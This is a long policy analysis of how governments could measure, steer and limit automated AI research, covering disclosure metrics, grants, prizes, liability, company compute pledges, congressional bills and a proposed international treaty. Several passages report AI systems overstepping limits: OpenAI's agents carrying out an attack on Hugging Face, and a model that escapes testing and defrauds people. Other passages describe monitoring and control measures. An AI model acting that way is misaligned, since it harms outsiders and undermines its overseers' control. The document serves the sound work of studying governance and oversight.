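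Companies also fear lawsuits. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an AI evaluator's notes in the same way. When examinations are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them face this risk. Requiring examinations at every frontier company would remove that unfairness.

### Gaming the figures

A company that knows which figures officials watch can improve those figures without improving its conduct. The company in the mock filing could lower its reported share of autonomous computing by having an engineer approve each agent's plan once a day and then no longer counting the agents as autonomous. It could raise its review rate by splitting harmless changes into many small ones and approving them in bulk.

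Fixed definitions help, but companies can also use them to see exactly what to avoid. Officials could make gaming harder by comparing figures that should move together. If autonomous computing fell while agents made more changes than ever, an examiner would have a reason to visit. Records from data centres and tips from employees would also help, because the company does not control them.

### Would anyone act on the information?

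Information does little good unless officials and companies act on it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, for example, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on the automation of their research, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. In their academic proposals, Chan, Padarath and colleagues also do not say how much automation would be too much.

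ARI would make each company's safety framework state in advance which results require a response and when the company must notify the government. For example, if the company in the mock filing had promised to restrict its agents when people reviewed less than 40% of their changes, the fall from 50% to 30% would have required it to act. But the promise would also give the company a reason to count quick glances as reviews, so examiners would need to read some of the changes themselves.

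## How can research be steered without forbidding any of it?

Governments can change what companies study by changing how much the research pays. They can reward neglected work with grants, prizes or purchase orders, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or fund someone else to do what companies neglect. A company can refuse the money and continue its research as before.

### How large a payment?

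In the earlier example, line A (a more capable product) earns the company 3 and costs everyone else 1.5. Line B (safety tests anyone can use) earns it 1 and gives everyone else 3. The table shows which line the company picks under different policies.

| Policy | A is worth | B is worth | Company picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | A |
| Company pays for all the harm | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| Payment of 0.6 for B | 3 | 1.6 | A |
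| Company pays for half the harm, payment of 0.6 for B | 2.25 | 1.6 | A |
| Company pays for all the harm, payment of 0.6 for B | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |

Even if courts work perfectly, liability alone fails because it doesn't reward the company for B's benefit to other people. With full liability, a payment of just over 0.5 is enough to change the company's choice, compared with more than 2 without any liability.

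The payment is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to the company. If raising 1 in tax costs the economy an extra 0.3, a payment of 0.6 costs society 0.18, while society gains 2.5 from the switch from A to B. But officials would not know these figures, and the company has reason to exaggerate what it would lose by giving up A. Officials could instead offer the money to every developer and university and see who would do the work for the least.

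### Protective technologies first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a rule for choosing which technologies to favour. Wen's *Differential technology development* (2024) quotes his later wording, in which society should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risk of human extinction. A government can accelerate beneficial technologies without forbidding any research.

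In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) treat steering research as a question of when technologies are developed. They draw on climate policy, where governments sped up low-emission technologies that could replace dirtier ones. Other technologies, such as vaccines, reduce a danger without replacing its source. The published version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), applies the same reasoning to AI and synthetic biology.

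How well this works depends on the field. Fist and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and defenders fixed it in time. Defences against a pandemic take much longer to distribute than a software fix, so for some biological dangers Fist and colleagues also want controls, such as checks on people who order synthetic DNA.

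The main objection is that much research can both protect and endanger people, including alignment research and the search for software flaws. Protective research may even depend on dangerous capabilities being developed first, since it is hard to test a method for catching deceptive models before any model can deceive.

A funder can steer research partly by favouring work that helps defenders more than attackers. For example, software that writes and installs repairs helps a system's owners more than its attackers, because attackers don't need repairs. Nobody can make this judgement reliably about more basic research, so a government would do better to fund several approaches than to bet on one.

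Fist and colleagues also object that Bostrom's principle gives too little weight to benefits. They cite a list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year. Money spent on AI defences could have funded these technologies instead.

### Grants

A grant pays for research in advance, so it suits work with no obvious customer. Fist and colleagues estimate that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year. OpenAI spent about that much on research computing each week in 2024.

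Britain has one of the largest public programmes. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft, and had awarded grants to 60 projects. The grants average at most £450,000, which is enough for a small team but not for a large training run. The response to the fund is good evidence that researchers want to do this work, but it is too early to know whether the work will make models safer.

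American science agencies have larger programmes with other aims. The National Science Foundation announced $100 million for AI research institutes in July 2025, and the Department of Energy announced $68 million for AI in science in September 2024.

According to Fist and colleagues, American researchers can wait up to 20 months for grant money, while Anthropic finished three models in about four months of 2026. They recommend quick, flexible awards and large grants to whole institutes, because AI research increasingly needs engineers and computers that a single professor cannot provide.

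### Prizes

The sponsor of a prize pays only for success and doesn't have to choose the method. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, used a prize to speed up the development of defensive AI. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The winners received $4 million.

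Competitors for a prize have to pay for their work before they know whether they will win. In the example, a company that faces full liability needs more than 0.5 to choose B. If it has a 50% chance of winning, the prize has to be more than 1. Small teams may be unable to take that risk, so DARPA gave some small companies $1 million each to take part.

Judges also need a result they can check. They can test whether a repair works, but it is much harder to say what would prove that a method will keep future models honest.

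### Advance purchase commitments

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that companies haven't developed yet or don't make in large enough quantities. The best-known success was with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Companies had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay so little.

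In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers that agreed to supply these countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose received about another $3.50 a dose on their early supplies. By 2020 the programme had reached about 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Pneumococcal vaccination rates in these countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rates for rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment.

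The comparison with rotavirus is fairly good evidence that the promise worked. But pneumococcal vaccines were already on sale or in late trials, so the money mainly paid for production. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that a promise can lead to an invention.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is a closer match for research. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. Fist and colleagues note that the first fully approved mRNA vaccine took nine months to develop, less than a tenth of the usual time. The purchase promise only partly explains this speed, because the government also streamlined its rules and the pandemic guaranteed huge demand.

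A government could make a similar promise for AI, for example to buy software that reliably detects sabotage in the code that trains new models. The specification would be harder to write than it was for vaccines, because buyers could count doses and regulators already knew how to test them. A developer could build a detector that passed the government's test but missed kinds of sabotage that nobody had thought to include.

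### Government procurement

Ordinary government purchases can also create a market. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. The average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to little more than $2 in 1968, and by then private customers were buying most of them.

The US government already steers some AI research through its spending. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook puts planned American defence spending on autonomous systems and AI at $13.5 billion, and says it has drawn more private capital into defence technology than ever before (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The $13.5 billion is 135 times the yearly funding that Fist and colleagues report for technical safety research, though much of the defence money will buy equipment.

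Agencies could use the same orders to require safer products, such as models that keep complete records of what their agents do. Once a developer has built such a feature for one large customer, it can offer it to others cheaply. But agencies buy for their own needs, and a defence ministry's may differ from the public's. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and a customer that does this may reward less cautious suppliers.

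### Public computing

Public computers let academics study subjects that companies neglect. In January 2023 a US federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource that would give researchers computing power, data and software. That is about $430 million a year, or 9% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

The National Science Foundation has run a much smaller pilot since January 2024, partly with computing power that companies donated. The pilot had served more than 400 research teams by mid-2025. This shows demand, but the number of teams doesn't measure discoveries.

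Extra computing power will change the direction of research only if the recipients choose different topics. Universities have followed companies into language models, and might use free computing power to continue that work. Whoever runs the computers could reserve some capacity for neglected subjects. But some of the most useful safety work would also require access to the leading companies' unreleased models, which they could not provide.

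### A publicly run laboratory

A government could also do the research itself and publish the results. The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, is an encouraging precedent. Fist and colleagues credit it with helping to prevent broad patents on raw genetic sequences. The project also spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions.

Celera, a private rival to the public Human Genome Project, sequenced some genes first and restricted the use of its data until the public project had sequenced them too. The economist Heidi Williams later found 20–30% less follow-up research and product development on those genes than on genes that had always been public. This is strong evidence that who does the research can affect what others discover later.

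The Genesis Mission is the nearest American equivalent in AI. President Trump ordered it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. The department is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them, and use the models to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. The aim is to double the productivity of American science within ten years. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the work, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to collaborate. The order gave the department until August 2026 to show that the system worked on at least one scientific problem.

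The mission steers AI towards science and national security. It is not mainly a safety programme and relies on private companies for chips and some of its models. A public laboratory that tried to match the leading companies would cost far more, since the hardware for xAI's Colossus alone cost about $7 billion. It would also struggle to recruit on public salaries and would add another competitor to the race. A laboratory that only tested models and built defences would not add a competitor, but it would need access to the companies' models.

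### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harmful research without requiring officials to decide which research is harmful. Insurance can strengthen the effect, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents may inspect its customers and charge careful ones less.

American courts can probably already hold AI developers liable for some harms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this but thinks that lawsuits are a poor way to govern what customers do with a model:

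- Only about half of the money that defendants pay reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.
- Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so courts set few precedents. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries.
- Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame.
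- In the 1980s uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine makers, day-care centres and many others.

Ball also compares AI with electricity and the telephone, whose providers don't pay damages when a customer uses the service to commit a crime. The comparison is only partly convincing because, unlike a telephone network, an AI model may carry out a harmful request itself, and its developer can test whether it will help with a cyberattack and train it to refuse.

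His criticism excludes some accidents. He thinks a company should probably be liable if a model escapes during testing and defrauds people, which is similar to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

Insurers set prices from past claims, and few of these involve AI. A fault in one popular model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies.

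### Private oversight in exchange for legal protection

Ball instead proposes offering companies protection from some lawsuits if they accept stricter oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm from other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

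Several private bodies would compete, so they could try different methods and specialise, for example in open models. The idea draws on work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Companies might choose the most lenient body, so Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, because it could lose its own protection after a competitor's accident.

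Lines A and B illustrate when a company would accept this bargain. Suppose customer misuse causes all the harm from A, and certification requires the company to put a fifth of its computing power into B.

- A certified company earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and pays nothing for the harm.
- An uncertified company that pays for all the harm earns 1.5, so certification is a good deal.
- If courts make uncertified companies pay only a tenth of the harm, staying out earns 2.85, and the company does not join.

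In this example, the company joins only if it would otherwise expect to pay more than 0.4, or about 27% of the harm. The scheme therefore depends on the lawsuits that Ball wants it to replace. If the company joins, society gets 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1.5 from A alone but only half of the 4 that B alone would bring.

Victims of misuse would lose the right to sue a certified developer, even if its standards proved inadequate. The commission might also hesitate to use its main power, which is to revoke a private body's licence. If that body had certified most of the leading companies, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once.

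The September 2026 accord also provides for outside assessment, but without the government licence or the legal protection. Its promise of regular meetings may matter more. Companies that agree to share safety research or slow down together risk breaking competition law, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The newsletter suggests that the accord might partly shield such cooperation from competition claims. Ball's private bodies could also do this by passing safety information between competitors.

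### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Companies can also promise to devote more of their own resources to safety. The most famous promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Six people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

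Five senators then asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would still allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, which could include work by any team. The original announcement allows this reading, since OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But it also introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, so the team's members had good reason to expect most of that 20%.

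The wording made the promise almost impossible to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If a company starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its total every year, it has 1,600 after four years, and the promised 20 units are 1.25% of the total.

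### More recent commitments

Anthropic estimated that safety work got about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, but the estimate does not commit the company to any future share. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. That makes the estimate cautious, but another company could count the same work as safety and report a much higher share. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated to slow down.

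After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it would not charge customers for it. If the system covered half of the company's work, total computing costs would rise by 10%. Unlike the 2023 pledge, this spending grows with the amount of risky work. An auditor could also check whether the monitoring was running.

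In March, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants within a year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024. The $1 billion is ten times the yearly funding for technical safety research that Fist and colleagues report, but the foundation named health research and AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health among its main subjects. Its wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give when the company does well.

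### Where would the computing power come from?

A company that gives more computing power to safety has to take it from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among making its models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. Taking it from customers leaves them with less service now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time but leaves customers worse off later. If finishing the capability research would greatly improve what customers get, it is better to take the computing power from customers alone. Otherwise, the company should take some from capability research too.

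In Gan's main example, shifting resources from serving customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These results depend on his assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. But they suggest that a company could substantially reduce its risk without slowing its research if it were willing to serve its customers less well for a time.

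Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share before it knows which safety methods will work. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable, as much alignment research has done.

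## Should governments limit some lines of AI research?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the possible need to slow automated AI research. By the time IFP wrote about it, more than 1,300 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior managers at Google.

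The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of this research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that society might need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or legal means to slow everyone down together. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could still support this request, since governments might never use the tools.

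Some signatories would go further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing a way to coordinate before the government got involved.

The signatures are good evidence that people close to the research take its dangers seriously. They are weaker evidence that limits would work, because people who train models may not know how to enforce rules. The statement also leaves open what governments should limit, and when.

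### Moving resources at a threshold

IFP proposes a more specific version of pacing. Officials would first decide which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, making its models safer, or helping society withstand attacks.

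For example, the AI agents of the invented company in the mock filing used 30 million of its 120 million chip-hours of research computing, or 25%. If the threshold were 20%, or 24 million chip-hours, the company would have to move 6 million to work that people direct. If all 6 million went to safety research, the computing used for safety research would double from 6 million to 12 million chip-hours, and total research computing would stay the same.

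This counts as a limit rather than steering if the company cannot refuse. IFP writes about incentives, but an incentive might fail when a company expects automated research to put it far ahead of its rivals. To be sure of the result, a government would need a binding rule.

IFP wants any limits on AI research to cover only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It expects that AI could still improve much faster under these limits than it does today. The purpose would be to prevent jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

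### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would limit frontier AI. The main ones differ a good deal in what they would control.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Status | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Discussion draft, 2 December | Safety standards, blocking of models, bounds on the pace of research |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Introduced 3 December | Approval before release |
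| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Introduced in July, revision outlined 19 November | Evaluations and blocking of dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | In committee | Orders to slow or shut down a system |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | In committee | Security review before deployment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Introduced in September | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI |

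#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating the pace of research without banning it. Its central clause, quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the resources they use to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

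Requiring human oversight would also limit the speed of research. Under Amdahl's law, if checking the AI's work takes people a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, research can go at most ten times faster. The company could raise that limit by hiring more people to check, but not by adding more AI agents.

Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal use and release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the government could impose civil penalties and states could adopt stronger rules.

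The draft, which the sponsors released on 2 December according to Targeted News Service, has two weaknesses. Companies would specify the bounds, so the draft's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether CAISI had the expertise to reject bounds that were too loose. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

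#### Licences and reviews

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, turning the government's current informal practice into law. But a rule that applies only at release would let a company keep using an unapproved model to build the next one.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding safety standards for all models. The original July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to cover a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. It would also have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own. Representative Lori Trahan's revision keeps stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

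The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive systems. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. But the bill probably would not have covered that attack, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

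The American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a powerful model before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a company could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. This would prevent the kind of backlog that once held up new drugs, but an understaffed agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

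Other proposals would mainly test models or gather information:

- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up tests before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, reproduced on congress.wiki, would have officials analyse models' ability to automate AI development and recommend licensing requirements.
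- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to the employees' statement.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies instead of models. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate and would have to reapply every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is still a framework, not a bill. It would give Congress enormous power over each company without specifying which research is dangerous.

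### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A company that broke the law could lose its right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

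The hardest part is defining superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, carried in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines it more broadly, including a system that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

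Today's best models match or beat skilled people at many tasks in mathematics and programming, so under the broader wording, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale are illegal. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, so the sponsors would need a more precise definition, such as a list of tests.

The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the new department worked. NIH was slow to replace its first guidelines on genetic engineering, even though it already had staff. But a pause would give officials and companies a strong reason to finish the rules.

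Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A ban on that process would be easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, since officials would look at how a company works instead of judging how intelligent its model is. They would still have to decide how much a company could use AI to develop AI before it violated the ban.

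### Waiting periods and computing caps

Some proposals would slow automated research without stopping it. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it. He wants companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

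If a company had to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build another, a chain of models that each helped build the next could grow by at most four models a year (365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4). A 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic has recently finished about nine models a year. It could keep up that pace, but it would have to use older models to help build the new ones. The wait would give people time to find a fault in one model before that model influenced another.

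Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts.

Anthropic had earlier supported much weaker limits. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that the company showed to legislators in October. Under the draft, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development or internal use, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. A company whose models have just been withdrawn by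 official letter has reason to want a judge involved. But whether a risk is imminent is a poor test for research, because the danger from a model that builds other models may take months to appear.

California may act before Congress does. The governor's recommendations include the power to cap how much computing a company gives to AIs doing AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin considers the plan stronger than anything he has seen a government propose.

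### Could any of the bills pass?

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sanders plans to revive his bill in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

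These majorities are too small to pass a law over the president's opposition. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat agreed, that would require up to 31 Republicans in the House, depending on the final count, and 11 in the Senate.

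Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", although he seemed to mean AI in general. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects Democrats to have difficulty but notes that some Republicans are also worried. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies openings for bipartisan legislation. Testing and reporting requirements therefore have a better chance of passing than a ban.

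The parties also have to agree on what happens to state laws. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws in return for a federal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. If Congress accepted that bargain, California could lose its power to cap automated research before using it.

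### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, proposes a worldwide halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China. It would control training runs by their size:

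| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is about a thousandth of the computing power now used to train the leading models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much as the treaty would allow. The treaty would therefore stop frontier developers, as well as many start-ups and universities, from training large models. People could keep using existing models.

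Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Countries that refused to take part could face export controls and sanctions, and eventually other action to disrupt their projects.

#### Why the treaty would restrict research

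A limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. An ability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^24 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, after four years. Soon afterwards the requirement would fall below 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty requires no monitoring.

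Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like that could make the thresholds ineffective with little warning.

The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the alternative would be to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

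The halt might last for decades. It would end when researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the halt. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or gives more weight to the lives that better medicine could save, would reach a different conclusion.

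The people who proposed the treaty admit that there is no political will for it and suggest starting with measures to build trust and transparency. Even people who reject the treaty can use it to see how much a government would have to control to stop this research for a long time.

### Can officials measure a threshold?

A limit on how fast models improve would be closely tied to the danger, but hard to enforce. Suppose the law capped progress at twice its old speed. The main public estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Officials who had to be confident of a breach would let Anthropic continue, because the low end of that range is below 2, while officials who could act on a plausible breach would already have stopped it, because the high end is above 2.

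It isn't obvious whether governments should wait for certainty before limiting a line of AI research or act early. Waiting makes sense if a mistaken order would be very damaging and the danger builds slowly, but not if one more generation of models could do irreversible harm. Legislators would have to make that choice openly, because better statistics might not arrive in time.

Officials can measure computing power more easily than research itself, but a cap on it would loosen as AI became more efficient. If agents came to need a third as much computing power for the same work, a cap of 24 million chip-hours would allow three times as much automated research. The regulator would have to lower the cap to 8 million to keep the amount of research constant. It would also have to decide whether an agent that improves a company's coding product is doing AI research, since the same improvement may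 help train the next model.

A computing threshold could work better as a reason to inspect a company than as a limit. Inspectors could examine how fast the models are improving and how much of the work people still understand.

### Can anyone observe algorithmic research?

A new training method may start as a few lines of code and an experiment on a small model. Scher and colleagues think governments could still enforce a research ban, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the treaty allowed.

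Automated research weakens this argument. If AI agents can do most of the work, a company or government could continue the research with a small, loyal staff, and fewer people could expose it. But agents need computing power and can leave detailed records of what they do. If a company cooperates and gives inspectors full access, they might find it easier to read those records than to learn what a human researcher had been thinking about.

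The limit on unmonitored chips would not solve the problem. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of full speed would pass 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to require approval, in about 18 days. They would need about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. A developer with a small cluster could not secretly train a model above that threshold in any useful time, but could test many new ideas.

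### Would the research move?

Wiblin argues that California's companies could not leave quickly enough to escape its rules, because they could not move all their researchers within months. The state could also apply its laws, within limits, to companies that do business there. This is convincing for a rule that only has to last a year or two. Companies would have more time to adapt to a permanent rule, for example by building their next data centres and hiring their next researchers elsewhere.

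Companies could also hide research without moving it abroad. Requiring a licence to release a powerful model gives a company a reason to keep the model for its own use. A cap on automated research might lead a company to describe that research as product development. These risks are greater where officials have no access to the company's records.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It could take longer, since Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, but a long American halt would eventually leave the lead to someone else. The United States could pause for a few weeks to fix a dangerous model without China's agreement, but a halt of many years would require it.

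### What could the United States and China verify?

The two countries could check some claims about computing power today, but hardly any about algorithms.

| One country's claim | Could the other check it now? |
|---|---|
| It has no very large secret data centre | Probably, using intelligence, supply records and signs of power use |
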